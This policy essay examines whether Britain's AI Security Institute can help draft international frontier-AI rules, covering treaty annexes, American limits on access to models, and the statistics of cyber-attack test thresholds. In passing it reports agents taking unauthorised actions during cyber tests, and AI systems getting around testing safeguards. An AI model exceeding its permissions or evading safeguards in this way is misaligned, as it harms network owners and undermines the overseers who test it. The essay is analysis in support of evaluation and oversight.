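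Verification goes further, because governments would check on one another as well as on companies. The same article proposes inspections of the most capable systems, modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency and based on monitoring computing power. Specialists could write most of the procedures, as they did for the monitoring annexes of the nuclear test-ban treaty. AISI would need help, since its staff mostly test models and an inspector would also have to account for chips in a data centre. The procedures can be used only if governments agree to let inspectors in. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that Norway, Finland and their partners want an international agency to oversee frontier AI. But Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejects any centralised international control.

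AISI's role in settling disputes would be limited to establishing the facts. Governments choose between courts, arbitrators and talks, and they tend to prefer talks. Under the Council of Europe convention, for example, parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. Expertise in testing AI models is even less relevant to the rules on entry into force, such as how many ratifications to require. The convention takes effect a little over three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it (SCL, *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of AI*, 2024).

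Drafting the amendment procedure would take both technical experts and lawyers. AISI could estimate how soon a test will need replacing, which its recent experience suggests might be within months, and lawyers would write a procedure to suit. Amendments to the Council of Europe convention take effect only after every party accepts them, which would be too slow for a list of AI tests. The Chemical Weapons Convention's no-objection procedure would be faster, but only ministers can decide whether they trust the experts enough to use it for an AI agreement.

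AISI would also have rivals for drafting the technical annexes. AI companies have offered to develop common standards through the G7, a small group of rich democracies, and are already standardising how models connect to outside tools. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends a similar process that would serve more than the companies' own interests. The companies know more than AISI about how they build their models, but governments that want an author with no products to sell may still prefer AISI.

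### Who negotiates for Britain

AISI advises the people who will negotiate the Manchester Compact. The main negotiator will be Britain's G20 sherpa, normally a senior official at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office supports the sherpa with briefings and with positions it has cleared with other departments. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, expects detailed discussion of AI to begin only in 2027. Enikos.gr reports that he told Politico the sherpas' first meeting, in December or January, and another in March usually set the frame for what leaders will try to agree. The leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November, so AISI may have to argue for a new test or threshold at least eight months before they see it.

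Burnham's model from 2008 also included small working groups, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported. If he revives them, AISI's scientists could sit in these groups beside British diplomats. The scientists would find it easier to explain why a proposed test would fail there than in a full G20 meeting.

The Foreign Office's legal advisers, by contrast, make sure that a text creates legal obligations only where ministers want them. In British practice, the parties to a treaty "shall" do something, while the participants in a political document "will" do it. A scientist drafting an annex could easily write "shall" out of habit, and the lawyers would take it out. If the compact later became a treaty, they would also work on the clauses about ratification, disputes and withdrawal.

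Ministers decide what Britain wants. On 30 November Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. A Cabinet committee's decisions bind the whole government, so this committee could settle a dispute between departments over, say, whether foreign inspectors may enter a British laboratory. The sherpa could then negotiate without fearing that another minister would disown the result.

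AISI has unusually direct access to these people. It works in the same office as the prime minister's staff. Jade Leung, now AISI's vice-chair, was its chief technology officer when she became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. She reported directly to him and divided her time between Downing Street and AISI, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). A warning from AISI's scientists therefore need not go through the Foreign Office first.

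Burnham asked AISI to put its most serious concerns in a letter in time for his appearance before MPs on 30 November, one of Politico's sources said. Another said that he and his team worked on the four principles over the weekend before the hearing. If the sources are right, the scientists supplied the evidence and the politicians wrote the principles, much as the middle position proposes. Similarly, AISI's trends report of December 2025 was "not intended to make policy recommendations", DIGIT reported.

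The principles were evidently rushed. Lord Clement-Jones, who chairs a cross-party parliamentary group on AI, said that they needed much more work. AISI was careful in the letter, and described its main conclusion as "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times. But the prime minister chose the date of this scientific warning, and a foreign official who learns that may wonder whether he also influenced what it said.

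### What AISI can show other delegations

AISI's most persuasive evidence is often the hardest to share. Developers that give it unreleased models don't want competitors to learn what those models can do, and AISI depends on their goodwill for access to future models. AISI has published results for some individual models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, but its trends report aggregates results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Delegations can see from aggregated figures that AI is improving quickly, but they can't tell which company's model should concern them.

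Security classification adds a second barrier, because AISI works with the security agencies and some of its findings would help attackers. A full account of how a model helped to plan a biological attack is one example. Britain has long-standing arrangements for sharing secrets with a few close allies, but the G20 includes China and Russia. British officials also normally need American permission to pass on secrets they received from the United States.

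A British negotiator may therefore know that a proposed threshold is too high but be unable to say why. The other delegations would have to take Britain's word for it, and some would suspect it of using secrecy to win an argument.

AISI could avoid part of the problem by demonstrating its methods on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Scientists from several countries could run the test together and check each step without disclosing a developer's confidential information. They have some practice at this, since the International Network has held joint testing exercises. Britain helped lead the second and third, but the United States took part in neither, according to Rachovitsa.

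Such a demonstration would show that a method works, but it would be less useful for showing how urgent the danger is, because the most capable models are usually closed. Confidentiality therefore leaves AISI better placed to argue over the annexes, where it can rely on methods that anyone can inspect, than over the main text, where Britain would more often need results it cannot disclose.

### How an annex can change the meaning of a duty

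Defenders of a larger British role have a good reply to this division of labour. Suppose the main text of an agreement says, "A developer must notify its government before releasing a model above the capability level in Annex A." Diplomats may spend weeks on that sentence and still have to read the annex to find out which companies it covers.

Annex A might contain twenty hacking tasks and set the threshold for notifying the government at ten. A model that gets one attempt at each task and no extra software might complete six, while the same model with better tools and several attempts might complete twelve. The developer would have to notify its government only in the second case. The model and the main text would be the same in both cases, so whoever wrote the testing instructions would have decided whether notification was required.

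A definition could matter just as much. If "releasing" means making a model available to customers, a company could use a powerful model privately to build its successor without having to notify anyone. Burnham fears that kind of development most. If the annex defined "releasing" to include use inside the company, the duty to notify would reach much further. An AISI scientist could propose this as a technical clarification, and some delegations might not notice how much it changed.

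Most governments would notice, though, because the large ones have technical advisers too. The negotiators in Strasbourg foresaw something similar when they refused to let HUDERIA guide the interpretation of their convention. Governments can also keep the important definitions in the main text, or insist on approving every change to the annex.

How closely ministers examine a threshold will probably depend on what happens to a company that crosses it. Notifying a government is a small burden, so if that were all a company had to do, ministers might leave the level to the experts. If crossing it delayed a release, every government with a large AI industry would want to argue over the list of tasks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues separate the threshold from its consequences in their plan for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Governments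 would first specify the thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, they would give it incentives to move resources away from its most dangerous research. That order makes sense for analysis, but negotiators who can foresee the consequences will bargain over the thresholds too.

Setting the level also requires a judgement about how much danger is worth accepting to avoid slowing a useful product, which testing cannot settle. AISI could tell ministers how many current models would complete six, ten or fourteen of the tasks, and what an amateur might do with the help of each. But if it wrote a single number into the draft, it would be making that judgement for them. Offering a range of levels, with the likely effects of each, would leave the choice to ministers, who have to defend it.

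The middle position is therefore right about who should decide, but the annex itself contains both technical and political questions. AISI has its strongest claim to writing the testing instructions and a weaker claim to setting the threshold. Governments should settle what a company must do after crossing it. AISI's influence could still outlast the first agreement. Governments might easily accept a threshold in 2027 because crossing it triggers only a letter, and a later summit might decide that crossing the same threshold also triggers a delay. AISI would then have helped to write a much stronger rule than anyone had negotiated, unless governments reopened the annex first.

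## The case that Britain's standing depends on the United States

To write good testing instructions, AISI has to keep testing the newest models, most of which belong to American companies. These companies share their models voluntarily, and the American government can tell them to stop. Sceptics of a leading British role argue that if British officials proposed terms Washington disliked, they would risk losing the access that gives their proposals weight.

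The United States can block a British text in the G20 as easily as a Norwegian one, because leaders adopt declarations by consensus. But Norway has no special access to lose, so its officials can write the clause they want and wait for the Americans to object. Britain does have special access to lose, which gives its officials a reason to leave the clause out of the first draft. For example, they might want testers from every country to have the right to examine a frontier model before its release, but decide that the idea is not worth a quarrel with the White House. Other delegations would never know that they had considered it.

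AISI would keep its staff and its software, Inspect, after a break with Washington, and it could still download and test open-weight models without permission. In June 2026, 42 security specialists claimed in an open letter that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. If they were right, a complete American ban would leave AISI testing models a few months behind the frontier. That gap would still make it harder to draft rules for the newest models, since a test can be out of date the first time AISI uses it.

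### Washington starts to choose who sees new models

Security specialists protested against American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The US government imposed the controls days after the models' release, and Anthropic responded by switching off access for everyone. A peer told the House of Lords that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act, according to Hansard.

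Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Trump had signed an executive order that month promising a voluntary process in which companies would show the government their models 30 days before wider release. OpenAI's executives said no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

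TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that officials met technology executives on 4 August to finalise a security review for closed models, which developers keep under their own control. The same month, two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. The White House insisted that the companies' participation was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

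In July the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded from the American restrictions that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, MLex reported. The committee also found that the government had no framework for technology partnerships.

AISI may have contributed to the change in Washington. In May the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules somewhat similar to the British approach, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI had shown that a government could learn something useful by testing models before their release. Once American officials wanted to do the same, they had a reason to test models before Britain did.

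### Mythos 5.1 and de Zoete's letter

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing security flaws, without first letting AISI test the model. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, and similar American organisations did get access. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that some people in Britain worried that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

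Anthropic did not explain its decision at the time. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5 had also been sold only to selected American organisations after a US government review, and AISI had still tested it. The limit on customers therefore does not explain why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently.

On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in Parliament about the withheld model. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Liam Byrne's Business and Trade Committee had been trying to meet AISI since July. On 7 September Byrne wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that AISI had taken almost two months to respond and had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne 2026, *Business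 and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for an answer by 15 September.

De Zoete wrote to the committee that month, acknowledging that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. He also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

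De Zoete claimed access to a range of models, which is less than access to every leading one. If the best models from different companies have similar abilities, AISI can follow the general trend by testing some of them. It can then still warn ministers if AI is getting better at hacking, or advise negotiators on which abilities an agreement should cover. But testing Astra would not show whether the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 work. To check whether a particular model complied with an agreement, a government would need access to that model.

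### The reported request and the reported reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to CNA, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.

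The request was reportedly about who should test first. The harm to AISI would depend on how long the American review took. AISI could still find a weakness in time for the developer to fix it if the review took a few days. If the review lasted until the model's release, AISI would lose its chance to influence the launch, even though nobody had formally refused it access.

The American official said that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra under the same policy only weeks earlier, presumably after the Americans had finished, and the news was less dramatic than it sounded. But the official may have been presenting a recent decision as an old one. Nobody has published the request, so it is hard to tell which is true.

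The Americans could reasonably have worried about security. In August AISI disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, though it found no resulting real-world harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 1 October AISI published an account of the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work still to do. But no official has publicly given security as the reason for the request, and the American companies had suffered worse incidents themselves.

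On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said talks with the Americans had made him confident that this would continue. But he warned that a country using someone else's technology should not assume any arrangement will last, The Indian Express reported.

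Named officials have confirmed that AISI went without Mythos 5.1, that it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and that it was testing new models by 12 October. Accounts of the White House request come from unnamed officials, including a British official who confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The reversal has weaker support, because Reuters had only the Telegraph's account of it.

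Narayan's announcement is consistent with a reversal but does not prove one, because the only model he named came from Google, and the White House had reportedly sent its request to OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not list every model under test, so it is unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. AISI's later cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that it kept or regained access to OpenAI's models.

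Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond that model. Their silence is little evidence either way, because their policy is not to discuss which models AISI can test. Narayan attributed the policy to commercial and security sensitivities in a written answer in March (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The policy may be sensible, but it creates a problem for a British negotiator, because other delegations cannot check whether Britain still has access to the models on which it claims to be an authority.

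### The call that Britain did not sign

On 21 September, three days before Politico's report, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal on frontier AI. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

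The leaders who signed it wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to consider an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and call governments together when AI passed certain levels of capability. Støre compared the proposed institution with the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

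Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission among the first supporters. Of these, Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and Türkiye belong to the G20, as does the European Union, so Burnham will meet several signatories in Manchester. Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates also signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

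The appeal is not binding. It creates no agency and does not say how capable a model must be before governments meet, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes. Signing would have committed Britain to very little, and its government agreed with much of the content. The principles Burnham published in November also call for human control, incident reporting and independent checks. Britain probably found the proposed institution harder to support, because Washington rejects centralised control of AI.

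Hughes reports that Darren Jones, the former minister who partly attributed Britain's caution to AISI's special access, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies". Jones had served in Keir Starmer's cabinet and knew how its ministers thought about American technology, but his account of Burnham's motives was his own interpretation. He already wanted Britain to go further, having called for a new treaty on superintelligence about two weeks earlier.

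The list of signatories gives his explanation some support. Canada and Australia both signed. They are among America's closest allies and have their own testing institutes, but neither had as much early access to American models as Britain. But France, Japan and India did not sign, though they did not have Britain's access to protect. Governments evidently had other reasons for not signing, and Britain may have shared some of them.

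Burnham replied that Britain's G20 plan would "bring together welcome initiatives from others", including Norway's. Although a future chair might well avoid backing one proposal before the talks begin, Britain already had its own and would not have been seen as neutral. Jones suggested that Britain sign and then offer to negotiate with Washington on the group's behalf. That would have given 21 countries a reason to work from a British draft.

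Another declaration, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), appeared on 9 November. Each new declaration gives delegations that dislike a British draft more agreed wording to quote.

In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, but that this should not weaken its relationship with the United States, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Two of the three countries she named signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal. By September Britain could no longer join its preferred partners without publicly supporting a kind of institution that the American government opposed.

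### Voluntary and statutory access

The European Union has tried to secure access to AI models through law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer for documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a serious risk to the whole Union, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access, which may include the source code. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

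AISI has no comparable power, but it often sees a model before release. The Commission's powers apply to models that companies put on the European market, and companies do not need its approval before launching them. AISI can therefore find a problem earlier, but the Commission is in a stronger position if a company does not want to cooperate.

Neither arrangement included access to Mythos 5.1. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, but it gained access to Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed it. The two sides spent the summer negotiating the kind of access ENISA would have, and American restrictions complicated the talks, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

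This was an unfair test of the AI Act because ENISA cannot use the Commission's evaluation powers, and much of the negotiation took place before those powers existed. But it suggests a gap in the law. If a company offers a model only to American organisations, the Commission may have no legal basis for demanding it, even if Europeans have good reason to worry about what it can do.

Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argues for combining British expertise with European enforcement. AISI can offer technical experts double the usual civil service salary because it counts their pay as research spending. Specialists in the Commission's AI Office work on annually renewable contracts that can last at most six years. A legal right to examine a model is not much use without people who know how to test it. If Britain and the Commission drafted standards together,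 they would have both. But Britain would then look less independent of the European Union, and Microsoft's Brad Smith thought that independence was one of the qualities that helped it in Washington.

Britain could also pass its own law. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Byrne's committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October, where it planned to ask whether the law should require independent testing. But at the end of November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help, according to 10 Downing Street.

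A British law would help most with a reluctant company. Parliament could threaten the company with a fine or bar its model from the British market until AISI had tested it. The law would help much less if the US government opposed sharing the model. If Britain ordered an American company to share a model and the United States ordered it not to, the company would probably obey the United States, since most of its staff, computing power and investors are there. It could also leave the British market for a while, though that would inconvenience British users.

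It therefore matters who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1, and the public evidence is mixed. British officials initially spoke of protectionism among companies. Anthropic later said it was working with the American government to widen access, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. That suggests the company needed, or at least wanted, official approval. If so, British legislation would not have secured access to the model.

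Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, disagreed with the approach of the leaders behind the Norwegian and Finnish appeal. He argued that a global agreement would take years, while the European Union and the American government could already restrain the companies by enforcing existing laws, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Britain has neither the AI Act nor jurisdiction over the companies' headquarters, so it needs an international agreement more than the EU or the United States does. This explains its eagerness to draft one and also weakens its bargaining position.

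### What closeness to Washington can still do

Defenders of the British role can point out that the interruption was short. If the Telegraph was right, the Americans changed their minds within 17 days of Politico's report. British officials presumably argued for this, and few other governments could have persuaded the White House so quickly. But the White House could withdraw its permission again. Companies will probably release several more generations of models before the Manchester summit in November 2027, and British officials may have to repeat the argument each time.

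AISI also kept working during the reported hold. On 28 September it published results showing that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It already had that model, so the results don't show whether it had access to newer ones. AISI also deals with several developers, so if it lost access to one developer's models, it could still test the others'. That gives it little protection against the American government, though, because a single order could apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at once. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, which might give Britain some extra influence, but it belongs to an American company.

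A broker may benefit from being close to one side. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2003 that a mediator sometimes has to be biased to be believed. A neutral mediator who only wants a deal has a reason to tell each side that the other will concede no more, whether or not this is true. A government has more reason to believe this from a mediator who shares its interests, because that mediator would have pressed for more if it could. By this reasoning, the White House might believe a British warning that China will concede no more, even if it would dismiss the same warning from Norway.

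Kydd's mediator, however, is free to tell its friend the truth. Britain might hesitate to do so if it expected the White House to respond by delaying AISI's access to the next model. British officials can be close to Washington and still speak frankly, but this becomes harder when they need a favour from it every few months.

There is no public evidence that Washington has used access in this way. The American official gave a security reason for the request. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks before Burnham's speech at the United Nations, so this does not appear to have been retaliation for the speech, although Politico's report came two days after it. The episode did not stop Burnham from proposing the Manchester Compact, with checks by independent experts, even though Trump had rejected global rules.

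Burnham has not yet said whether those experts could be foreign or whether a developer's government could refuse them access. He may have left the details for later, or his officials may have avoided a question that would annoy the White House. The standards AISI is due to publish before the Miami meeting could show which explanation is more likely. If British officials propose a right of access for foreign testers and keep it in the draft after the Americans object, the sceptics will have overestimated how much Britain's dependence restrains it.

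## Whether AI test results can be written into obligations

Even if AISI kept its access to every new American model, it could help write an agreement only if its test results could support an obligation. Scientists can publish a result with caveats and revise it a month later, but a government that has promised to act on a result has to decide whether a particular model has passed the agreed threshold. The developer will challenge any uncertain result. AISI's simulated attack on a company network shows how hard that decision would be.

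### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI calls the test "The Last Ones". Experts built a simulated network of about 20 computers, divided into four sections, with weaknesses an attacker could use. A model starts with access to the network and tries to take over all of it in a sequence of 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

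In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it completed 22 steps on average, and that the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

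The simulated network has no defenders watching for intruders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. If a rule were based on this test, governments would learn which models could endanger a badly protected business, but not whether those models could endanger a well-defended one such as a bank.

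### A clause based on the success rate

Negotiators might turn the test into a rule like this:

> If a model completes the network-attack test in more than half of attempts, its developer must delay the model's release by 90 days and agree safety measures with its government.

Under this rule the later version of Mythos Preview would face a delay, while the earlier version and GPT-5.5 would not. Anthropic could object that six successes in ten attempts prove very little. The rule is about the model's true success rate, the share of attempts it would complete if AISI could repeat the test indefinitely under the same conditions. A model with a true rate of 50% would complete six or more of its ten attempts 38% of the time.

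Statisticians express this doubt as a 95% interval, a range calculated from the result by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. The table gives exact intervals, calculated directly from the binomial distribution, for four possible results.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Exact 95% interval for the true rate | Is the true rate above half? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | No |
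| 3 | 7% to 65% | Unclear |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Unclear |
| 9 | 55% to 99.7% | Yes |

Two to eight successes in ten attempts is not enough to answer the question, so it remains open for both versions of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. The difference between Anthropic's two versions could also be luck. If they were equally capable, chance would divide their nine successes at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI did have other evidence of improvement, because the later version completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

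Mistakes would be common in both directions. The rule would miss a model with a true rate of 60%, which it should catch, in about 37% of ten-attempt tests, and it would wrongly delay a model with a true rate of 40% in about 17% of them. If a developer could run the test three times and report only the lowest score, the rule would miss the 60% model about three times in four.

More attempts would reduce these errors. In the usual approximation, the interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) above and below the observed rate p, where n is the number of attempts. For an observed rate of 60% to exclude 50%, this margin must be smaller than 10 percentage points, which requires 93 attempts. The exact method is slightly stricter and requires about 110, so the drafters would have to specify which method they meant. An observed rate of 55% would need about 380 attempts by the approximation. Results further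 from 50% need fewer attempts. Nine successes in 30 attempts, the same 30% rate that GPT-5.5 achieved, would be just enough to exclude 50% by the exact method.

AISI could afford to run 93 attempts. It put the cost of one attempt with the full token budget at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so 93 would cost about $7,900. Newer models may cost more, but even ten times that sum would be small for an institute with a budget of tens of millions of pounds.

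Ministers would still have to decide how to treat a model when the results are uncertain. They could delay a model only if its whole interval was above half, which would favour the developer, or allow a release only if the whole interval was below half, which would favour the people the model might harm. On AISI's published results, the first rule would not delay GPT-5.5 or either version of Mythos Preview, while the second would delay all three.

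The choice of one half is just as political. An attacker who can keep trying does not need a reliable model. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The drafters might also prefer to count completed steps rather than completed attempts, to give credit for partial progress. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but its average of 16 steps out of 32 would exactly meet the one-half threshold.

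### Conditions the drafters would have to fix

Extra attempts make the estimate more precise, but only for one model under one set of conditions. The drafters would also have to specify those conditions, starting with the version of the model. In June Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted that some sceptics considered GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. GPT-5.5 did equal the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network, but the second version finished twice as often as the first.

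The computing budget matters because models got further into the attack when AISI let them use more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve beyond that. A low limit could therefore let a dangerous model through. In a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, though it knew the cap understated what they could do. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate the trend. Drafters would face the same choice between a fair comparison and a realistic estimate of the danger.

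They would also have to choose a unit for the limit, such as tokens or dollars. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. A limit in dollars would give the cheaper model about 70 times as many tokens, which might change the result.

Tools and elicitation are harder to specify. Testers decide what instructions a model receives, which software it can use, and how much time they spend improving both. The International Network's guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), advises testers to adjust these settings on one group of tasks and report the results from another, because otherwise they may fit the settings to the test. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for adjustment and the rest for the final result. AISI had only two simulated networks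 in May 2026, so a tester who prepared a model on "The Last Ones" would have had only one left to measure it on.

A test with safeguards off does not show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the cyber results for GPT-6 Astra reflected a special form of access called Daybreak Blue rather than the default product. OpenAI could fairly complain if a government used such results to delay the default product. The drafters could avoid the dispute by requiring one test with safeguards on and another with them off, and attaching different duties to each.

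They would then have to say who runs the test. AISI knows its simulated network best, but other governments will want to run the test themselves and will need the details to do so. If AISI published everything, developers could train their models on it, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI had a similar worry after Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently, in case Astra had seen the ExploitBench material in training.

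An open test has the opposite strengths. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes simulated networks built so that other researchers could reproduce the results. Any government could check a measurement made on these networks, and any company could practise on them. The paper also reports that models performed inconsistently across repeated runs, so even an open test needs many attempts.

Any test written into an obligation would also soon need replacing. UK AISI expects undefended networks to become too easy to distinguish between the best models, and plans new ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders. A model that completed 60% of attempts on the old network might complete 10% on a defended one. A threshold of "more than half" would then be much weaker, unless somebody had the authority to change it. Institutes could run both tests on the same models to look for an equivalent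 threshold, but there might not be an exact one because the defended network would test some different skills.

GPT-6 Astra already falls on both sides of the threshold, depending on the test. Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of attack scenarios. On another set, which uses real software and hardware, the rate was 63% for easy challenges, 30% for medium ones and 39% for hard ones. Astra solved none in the hardest group. A drafter could therefore include Astra by choosing the first set or exempt it by choosing the medium challenges from the second. The difficulty labels would not settle which test to use, since Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

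### What the joint tests found

For a threshold to bind several countries, their institutes need to get the same result when they test the same model. The International Network's members have run three joint exercises to find out what makes this difficult.

In the autumn of 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers gave Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B a set of school maths problems with definite answers, and all three teams showed it eight worked examples. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. When the teams compared code and logs, they found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on their length. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On the first scores, the model would have exceeded a 92% threshold in Britain and the United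 States but not in Singapore, because of differences in method that nobody had noticed.

The teams found the cause because they trusted one another enough to share everything. A government that suspected another of protecting a domestic company might not get the same cooperation.

They also gave the model a reading test, on which Britain scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. This time the differences came from how the teams instructed the model, not from a mistake. The American team had asked it to reason step by step and spent longer improving its instructions, while the others used basic ones. An agreement could reduce such differences by prescribing the exact instructions, but the same wording may suit one developer's model better than another's.

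*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, on testing in different languages. The third, in July 2025, was the most similar to AISI's network attack. It tested agents, which are models that can plan, use software and act over many steps. Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Institutes from other countries helped analyse the logs.

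*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the uncertainty intervals were wide even though each model had ten attempts at each task, especially after the analysts divided the results by setting. On one set of 79 tasks, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about half of the tasks, so a single attempt at any of these would have given a regulator very little information.

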